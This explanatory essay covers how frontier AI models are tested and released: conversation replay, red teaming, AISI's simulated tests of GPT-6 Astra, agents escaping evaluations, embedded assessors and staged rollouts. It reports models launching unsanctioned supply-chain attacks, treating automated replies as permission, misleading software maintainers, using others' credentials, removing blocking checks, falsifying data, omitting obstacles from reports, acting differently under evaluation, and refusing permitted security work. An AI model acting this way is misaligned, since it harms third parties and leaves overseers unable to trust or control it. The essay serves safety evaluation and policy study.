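Old conversations show how people used the previous model. When users found that o3 was good at working out where photographs were taken, they began sending it photographs for that purpose within a day. A sample of earlier conversations would have contained few such requests, so replaying them would have revealed little about the new use. Williams and colleagues accept that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model can do. Their sample also left out conversations with attached files and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's programming interface. Both exclusions would apply to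 a hospital that buys a business version and uploads patient records.

The method regenerates only one reply in each conversation. Regenerating several did not improve the forecasts much in preliminary experiments, but a single reply may not show harms that build up slowly. If a new model flattered its users from the first message, they might be saying quite different things by the fiftieth, but a replay would use the fiftieth message they wrote to the old model. This may be one reason the forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, although the researchers do not identify the cause.

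OpenAI says the method can't detect behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. It still relies on adversarial testing for the rarest and most severe failures.

The forecasts also depend on what the grader can detect. The same grader, a version of GPT-5, judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it consistently misses a certain kind of lie, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. Some behaviours can be detected only from the model's written reasoning, so the forecasts would become less reliable if models stopped reasoning openly.

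All of these results come from OpenAI, which developed the method and sells the models. It reports its failed predictions and corrections unusually openly, but outsiders cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations in 2023 and 2024 from people who had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Such forecasts are useful to outside researchers who have nothing better, but too inaccurate to support a decision on their own.

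Some outside assessors now have more access to AI models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so they may not check forecasts about public use.

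### A test that made models look worse

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports on a study in which models that often reason about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use.

The study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models' results on a test called Respecting Warnings with similar situations in anonymised Codex sessions. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and that, depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test attempts and 5 to 24 per cent of the real sessions.

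The models' behaviour seems to have depended on what they took the test to be about. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they concluded that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In the second case, they presumably treated the warning as one of the attacker's instructions, to be ignored.

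These figures do not prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, since some test cases may have been both more confusing and harder. The test cases also matched real sessions only approximately, and the sample was only six models. But the result makes evaluation awareness difficult to correct for. An evaluator could add a margin if awareness always made models look safer, but here the direction of the error depended on the model's guess about the evaluator's purpose, and another test could easily produce the opposite error.

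Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test could help a hospital choose between two models. But the hospital could not learn from it how often the chosen model would ignore a warning, which it would need to know to decide whether to use either one.

How often models mistook real work for a test may be just as important. They did so far more often in the newer study than in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned an evaluation, although the newer study looked only at programming sessions that involved warnings. A model that behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it may also do so in a real emergency that it takes for an exercise. Emergencies are rare and often contain strange or conflicting information, so they resemble tests more than ordinary work does.

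OpenAI now combines three approaches to measuring alignment. It uses fixed tests to compare models and to notice when a known problem returns. It observes models during training and in use, where they meet a wider range of situations. It also gives AI agents a large amount of computation to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that such a search does not show how often these failures happen in real use.

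A hospital could use all three approaches and also replay its own past cases whenever the supplier of its dosing system offers a new version. A command staff could use fixed tests and adversarial searches, but it has very few past crises to replay. Its exercises would be the closest substitute, but a model might detect that they are exercises.

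## What can red teaming establish?

Red teamers look for a model's failures, whereas replayed conversations show how it handles ordinary requests. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, sometimes within hours, but it cannot prove that none remains. The share of red teamers' attempts that succeed is also a poor guide to how often the system will fail in use.

### An exercise from start to finish

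*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises tests by outside experts. A hospital could follow much the same steps with its dosing system.

A red team would start by asking, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest for each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At the hospital, a hurried doctor might enter a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, leading the system to recommend a fatal overdose. An outsider might also tamper with a patient's record to cause an overdose. A pharmacist would be good at finding the first problem and a security specialist the second, so the answers determine who should be on the team.

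The organiser then chooses which version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but the findings may be out of date once the developer finishes training it and adds filters. A version with every planned safeguard is closer to the product, although it may still lack measures such as detecting and responding to abuse. Only the released product includes everything, and by then people are using it. The hospital should test the system with its own dose limit and a copy of its records, because a team that attacked the supplier's bare model would be testing a different system.

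The plan also sets the number of testers, their time and the computation they may use. Finding nothing serious in two afternoons is much weaker evidence than finding nothing serious in two months, so the organiser should report all three with the result.

Success should be defined in writing before red teaming begins. The hospital might count as a success any dose above the pharmacist's limit that reaches a doctor's screen without a warning. If the system is an agent, the definition also has to specify which methods are legitimate. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

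Testers record each finding with the exchange that produced it, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Some scales have only three levels, while OpenAI's scale for its programming agent runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The hospital's scale would need to reflect the harm to the patient and the chance that a nurse or pharmacist catches the error.

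The last step in red teaming is to fix the weaknesses found and test again. Red teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a class of requests that got past its filters for sexual images, and Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Developers often turn such findings into automated tests and run them on every later version. These tests show whether old repairs have held, but they overstate how much newer models have improved. OpenAI notes that its older models do worse on its fixed set of attacks partly because attackers wrote those attacks to defeat them. To learn whether a repair removed the weakness or just blocked the inputs that had exposed it, red teamers have to search for new attacks.

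### Experts, the public and automated attackers

Experts can recognise failures that other people would miss. Scientists helped OpenAI judge whether its o1 models could develop biological protocols, which few members of the public could have assessed. Experts also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. Red teamers testing speech in GPT-4o found that it sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice, a problem for which no benchmark existed. But experts are expensive, and a small team can try only a few ideas.

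Public contests, which offer prizes for successful attacks, bring in many more people with different habits and languages. They are less suitable for a system that handles patient records or secret intelligence, and contestants will concentrate on whatever earns the prize. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI's evaluations involved 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model proved vulnerable.

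Automated red teaming uses one model to attack another. It is cheap, and a developer can repeat it with each version, but the attacker may search only for the kinds of failure its designers had in mind. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this limitation matters. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injection attempts by OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On 1,810 attacks from an arena run by the company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts fell by a factor of only about three, from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 8.5 per cent for Astra.

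The two tests measure different things, so the factors are not strictly comparable. But OpenAI also uses its automated attacker to train its models, and a model may well learn to resist that attacker better than it resists others. An organisation that relies on automated tests should therefore include some attackers not used in training, as OpenAI did when it tested whether attackers could talk Astra out of its refusals.

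Manual and automated red teaming work better together. Ahmad and colleagues describe a process in which people find a new kind of failure by hand and a program then generates many variations of it. For the command staff, people would have to lead the red teaming, because the adversary is another state with its own aims and a program would have very few examples to vary.

### What a success or a failure proves

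A successful attack proves that the tested version had that weakness under the test conditions, but it doesn't show how far the result extends to other conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a capability shown in one context may not carry over to another.

AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computation.

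Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to be cautious about the models' success. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result still proves that the models could take over that network from that position, but not that they could take over a bank's network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest class.

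A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose that an assessor thinks beforehand that a serious weakness exists with probability *P*, and that the team would find it with probability *d* if it did. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists becomes

*P*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Pd*).

With *P* at 50 per cent, if a team with a 90 per cent chance of finding the weakness found nothing, the probability would fall to 9 per cent. If the team had only a 30 per cent chance, it would fall to 41 per cent. For some weaknesses *P* should start much higher. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that people could get round the safeguards of every system AISI had tested. If *P* is 95 per cent for such a weakness, the probability is still 66 per cent after the better team finds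 nothing.

Nobody knows *d* exactly. It depends on the team's skill, time and access. An organiser can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the team finds, but the estimate will probably be too high, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they would think to look for.

When red teamers nearly always succeed eventually, the time they take is more informative than whether they succeed. The department reports that the time AISI took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. That should deter a casual user but would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service, which can spend months looking. Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can use it in seconds. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks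 against the best-defended systems, so the hours a human team needs may overstate the protection.

A red team's successes and failures don't show how often a system will fail in real use. About 3.4 per cent of the 1.8 million attempts that Raconteur mentions produced harmful behaviour, but all the attempts were deliberate attacks. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, and a persistent attacker could see more. If attempts were independent, an attacker that succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time, as OpenAI's automated attacker did against Astra, would have a 3 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks may resist every attack, but the calculation shows why a percentage from a red-team exercise means little without the number of attempts.

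### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated everything around the model, so none of its actions reached a real network. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block harmful activity, to find out what the model would attempt without them.

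In each scenario, Astra was partway through a difficult cybersecurity exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be available. Most scenarios opened with a summary of the supposed earlier work. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), this let AISI imitate a long task without running all of it. AISI used some scenarios in early testing and kept the other 90 to measure the model's behaviour.

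Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier models. Such an attack tries to reach a target by corrupting software that others rely on. Astra often asked for permission first, which the earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

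The test shows that Astra can carry out such an attack in simulation and will sometimes do so without being asked. It also allows a comparison of the three models, since they faced the same kind of situation. The 29.2 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in real use, because AISI chose scenarios that resembled recent incidents and most users never give a model a nearly impossible hacking task.

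The rate also changed greatly with the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports full attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent is well below AISI's headline figure, perhaps because the two come from different sets of scenarios. A grid operator may worry more about the 2 attacks than the 60, because the 2 happened despite a clear prohibition.

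Because the classifiers were off in every run, the test measured the model and not the system customers use. AISI thinks OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but did not measure how much. Someone deciding whether to deploy Astra would want a second set of runs with the safeguards on. The results without them are useful because they show what would happen if the safeguards failed.

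AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on live networks. But a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack a real network by mistake. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds.

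OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and could not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's results support that caution. A company that had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra much safer than Sol in this respect, although AISI's results pointed the other way. How a model responds to one temptation is apparently a poor guide to how it responds to another.

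### When the test itself does harm

AISI had reason to simulate everything, because AI agents had been gaining access to real systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had breached its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations, because someone had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security also reports that in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files.

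AISI disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester announced further cases the same day. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to mislead its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

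These counts do not give a reliable rate either. They imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with Sol went out of bounds, but the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' classifiers. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The conditions do seem to explain why real targets were exposed, but they do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had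 everything they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone.

Testing practices changed quickly. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the fact. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI ran the Zero Energy test without internet access. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training and evaluations, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra uses tools, and let staff who receive the alerts stop it. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules.

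Safer tests are often less realistic, and a model that notices this may behave differently. AISI has accepted weaker evidence about behaviour on real networks to avoid endangering strangers, which is clearly the right choice for an agent that can attack those networks. The grid operator should likewise keep its red team on a simulator with no connection to the control room.

AISI built the Astra test from failures that had already reached real people, and it acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure before they appear in use remains an open problem. Once testers knew what to look for, they could measure it in a simulation within two months.

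### How much can outside testers see?

Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a short time. Apollo Research had Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one of Apollo's six test environments, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning also mentioned an evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

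With longer access, evaluators can answer questions that are beyond the reach of such a test, such as whether a model misbehaved during training or in the company's own work. OpenAI signed the agreements for its embedded assessments on 16 November 2026, and thezvi quotes the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months; two public reports |
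| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish lessons |

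Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know something is missing.

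The main objection is still that Altman promised more. In September he matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi notes that the assessors in these short pilots cannot read the company's internal messages and may talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

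An assessor with an employee's access could leak a model or have it stolen, but that risk does not explain why, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Longer contracts on the same subjects would not fix that. The assessments also do not cover customers' systems, so a hospital or a command staff would still need its own red team.

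## How does a staged rollout work, and what should open the next stage?

A staged rollout keeps a system's reach small at first, while people look for failures that tests and red teams missed. Before each stage, somebody has to decide what evidence will open the next stage (the gate), what finding will end the current one (the stopping rule) and how to withdraw the system (the rollback). OpenAI and Anthropic released most of their leading models of 2026 in stages, but outsiders often could not tell what would open or end a stage.

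### What a rollout can widen

A developer can expand a rollout by adding users, including new kinds of user, giving the system more permissions or autonomy, or letting its safeguards allow a wider range of requests. People usually describe a rollout by its number of users.

A system receives rarer inputs as more people use it, and unfamiliar ones when new kinds of user join. For example, a children's ward might start using a dosing system that staff have tried only on adults. Permissions determine what an error can affect. Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error can grow over several steps into a high-impact action. They therefore want evaluators to measure both what an agent achieved and how it worked, including how often it broke a constraint and whether its log is complete.

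It helps to expand only one thing at a time, such as who can use the system or what it is allowed to do. If a hospital extends its dosing system to three more wards and lets it write prescriptions for the first time on the same day, and errors then rise, staff cannot tell which change caused the increase. Evidence from one kind of expansion is also of little use for judging another. Ten million harmless chats do not show that the same model will stay within its task once it can log in to servers.

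### From shadow mode to general release

A hospital starts with shadow mode because it puts no patient at risk. The hospital keeps the system on one version and gives it read-only access to live records. For each patient, the system stores a recommended dose before the doctor chooses one, and the doctor never sees the recommendation. Pharmacists then review every case where the two doses differ, without knowing which came from the system. They also review a random sample of the cases where the doses agree, since both may be wrong. Medical researchers call a formal study of this kind a silent trial.

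Shadow mode cannot show how doctors respond to the advice, because nobody acts on the output. It also works better for single recommendations than for sequences. Suppose the grid operator's system would have disconnected one line during a fault, but the engineer disconnects another. The system's next recommendation is then based on a network state that its own choice would not have produced. To test a whole sequence, the operator needs a simulator.

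A developer usually starts with internal deployment, then gives access to a few vetted organisations, and then to a larger but limited group before general release. The conditions below are examples. The actual limits would depend on how much harm a failure could do.

| Stage | Gate to the next stage | Stop if | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Dangerous errors stay below a set rate over a set number of reviewed cases | The system recommends a potentially fatal dose that existing checks would miss | Disconnect the system from the records |
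| Internal deployment | A set number of fully logged sessions contain no unexplained breach of permissions | An agent gets round a restriction, or the monitoring fails | Halt all sessions, cancel the agent's passwords and inspect what it changed |
| Vetted users | Attackers hired for the purpose find no severe weakness that remains open, and honest users can finish their work | Someone misuses a partner's account, or a severe new failure appears | Close the partners' access |
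| Limited release | Rates of known harms stay within limits for long enough that slow ones would show | A rate crosses its limit | Return users to the old version, which the developer has kept running |
| General release | Each wider permission or looser safeguard gets a gate of its own | The same limits apply, under continuous monitoring | Restrict or withdraw the hosted system |

Bishop and colleagues' calculations showed that how much further use a period of safe use justifies depends on how confident the organisation was beforehand. The condition for opening the next stage should always specify an amount of evidence as well as a date, because with only a date, the next stage would start regardless of what happened in the current one. Someone who isn't responsible for sales should judge whether there is enough evidence.

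An organisation should also rehearse the rollback. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even though it only had to change the model on its own servers. By the time anyone stops an agent, it may have edited files, sent messages or copied a password, and restoring the old model would not undo those actions.

### How much harm a small stage prevents

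A simple model shows what small stages are good for. Let *N* be the number of uses a day, *p* the probability that a use fails, *d* the probability that anyone notices a given failure, and *L* the number of days between the first noticed failure and the completed rollback. On average, 1/*d* failures happen before someone notices one, and a further *NpL* happen before the system is off. The expected total is

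1/*d* + *NpL*.

Suppose that one use in 100,000 fails, people notice one failure in ten, and rollback takes three days. At 10 million uses a day, the developer should expect 10 failures by the time someone notices one and another 300 during the rollback, for a total of 310. If the first stage has only 1 per cent of that traffic, the developer should still expect 10 failures by the time someone notices one, but only 3 more during the rollback, for a total of 13.

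The smaller stage reduces only the second term. The first ten failures happen at any scale, though more slowly in a small stage, and only better monitoring can reduce their number. Ten clumsy answers hardly matter, but ten fatal doses are unacceptable, so the hospital needs evidence from shadow mode before the first real patient.

Small stages also have to last longer. With 100,000 uses a day, people would notice a failure about once in ten days, so a two-week stage would have about a 25 per cent chance of ending before anyone noticed the fault.

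### Withholding a model: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release became widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI feared people would use to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and outside researchers had found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's. Other researchers had also published a replica in August, so withholding the original did less to prevent misuse.

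The nine months gave people time to study how to detect generated text. But OpenAI released smaller models in the earlier stages, and these could not reveal skills that only the full model had. Anyone could also download the parameters, so OpenAI could not have taken back any version that turned out to be harmful.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, keeping the model on servers it controlled. It withheld the model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay written about two months later, reports that Anthropic had begun using the first version internally on 24 February and still had not released it publicly after four months. The restricted stage gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic could learn little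 from it about what the general public or criminals would do with the model, since neither group had access.

### When the government controls the gate

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation that would require powerful models to undergo testing and auditing, like cars or drugs. He wrote that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

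That same month the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model was off the market until July. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline published on 16 June, refers to a "White House shutdown". This rollback after release came from a government order, not from a stopping rule that Anthropic had set. AI Futures Notes says the controls were meant to delay deployment but does not say what evidence prompted them. A developer learns little about its model from such an order unless the government also says which finding would lift it. Users such as hospitals and grid operators need a fallback, because a supplier's model can become unavailable for weeks for reasons unrelated to how well it performs on their own cases.

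The government was involved earlier in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials the model's capabilities before launch and, at their request, began the release on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The public got access in July.

In cyberattack tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed the model below Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI still chose a phased release, partly because benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

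Organisers mostly learn from a stage what they set out to learn. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards would stop misuse and whether they would interfere with honest work. Both questions are about users, not about whether the model itself would attack something nobody had asked it to attack, as Sol later did in more than half the runs of one OpenAI test.

### OpenAI's Astra models

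GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which Sol had not. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI still released it in September, in phases. It started with a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow within days, and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group. This let OpenAI widen access to the model without loosening its cyber restrictions for most users.

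On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI stopped this launch on internal evidence, before the public could discover the problem, whereas it had launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. The halt did not cover the whole GPT-6.1 family. OpenAI evidently sold the lighter GPT-6.1 Sol, since Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares its price with that of its successor.

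On 17 November, fifty days after the halt, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the models were available to developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of Codex and of ChatGPT Work, a tool for professional tasks. Before widening its internal use in Codex, OpenAI had evaluated how the model behaved, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

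The published results do not make it obvious that GPT-6.2 Astra had cleared a higher bar. Its system card, which thezvi quotes, reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. They were also worse at first at resisting attempts to get round their rules, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Comparing a new model with the previous one is a reasonable way to catch deterioration, but it is a weak gate because any fault the old model had can pass through again. thezvi goes further, arguing that equal scores mean falling behind, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder.

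As OpenAI widened access, it also made the new models refuse more high-risk cyber requests by default than before. Infobae reports that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

On 23 November the rollout reached ordinary chat. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adapted for conversation, which OpenAI is giving to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. They can still fall back on the older GPT-6. In internal tests of difficult conversations with users under 18, the new version followed OpenAI's safety policy 91 to 94 per cent of the time, up from 77 to 80 per cent. *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) reports that, as of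 24 November, the company had given no date for the free tier or the cheaper Go tier. Paying subscribers are probably older on average than free users, so this stage may provide little evidence of how well the protections for teenagers work. A company also has commercial reasons to serve paying customers first, so its order of release may not be the one that would teach it most about safety.

### Pauses and fixed waiting periods

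On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced three separate measures. According to Scripps News, it paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may be used internally to assist research on future ones.

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed the launches because its safeguards are not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay in training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Satisfaction is a poor test for resuming unless the company writes down beforehand what would satisfy it.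 Otherwise the people who want to resume will be judging their own readiness while competitors are only months behind.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" as one of five principles for legislation. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help develop the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's own trial is much shorter. Both respond to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them.

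If every new model must wait *w* days before it helps to build the next, a company can go through at most 365/*w* generations a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, which would hardly restrain anyone, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows between four and six. The limit would start to matter only if development became much faster, which may be happening. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

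The wait also gives people time to test, but two weeks looks short for that. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active work. Sixty to ninety days would leave time for a full evaluation and some repairs.

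However, time alone does not make a model safer. If no result during the wait could keep the model from being put to work, the wait only slows research. Amodei's wider proposal, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would let regulators block either internal use or a commercial release. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internal deployment, and government agencies or licensed testers would run mandatory tests.

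A company that waits alone may also lose ground to competitors that don't. Amodei called the delays costly, although Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of waiting. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, so the two companies at least agree that the rules should be the same for every developer.

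### Objections to learning by gradual release

Vetted users don't act like adversaries, because they have contracts and reputations to protect and want the model to work. A month without incidents among them is therefore almost no evidence of what criminals would do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI addressed this by running attacks alongside the preview. It used more than 700,000 A100-class GPU hours on automated searches for ways around the safeguards, and outside experts continued to attack the model while the partners used it. This answers much of the objection, as long as the decision to open the next stage relies on the partners' experience to judge whether honest people can get their work done, and only on the attack results to judge how hard the safeguards are to break.

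Slow harms are harder to catch. If a fault affects 100 people a day at full scale and takes 60 days to produce a visible sign, it will have affected 6,000 people before anyone could notice. A first stage with 1 per cent of the users would reduce this to 60 people, but a two-week stage would end before any sign appeared, and the next stage would open. ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations failed in roughly this way. Some stages therefore need to last for months, and the developer should keep following the early users after later ones have joined.

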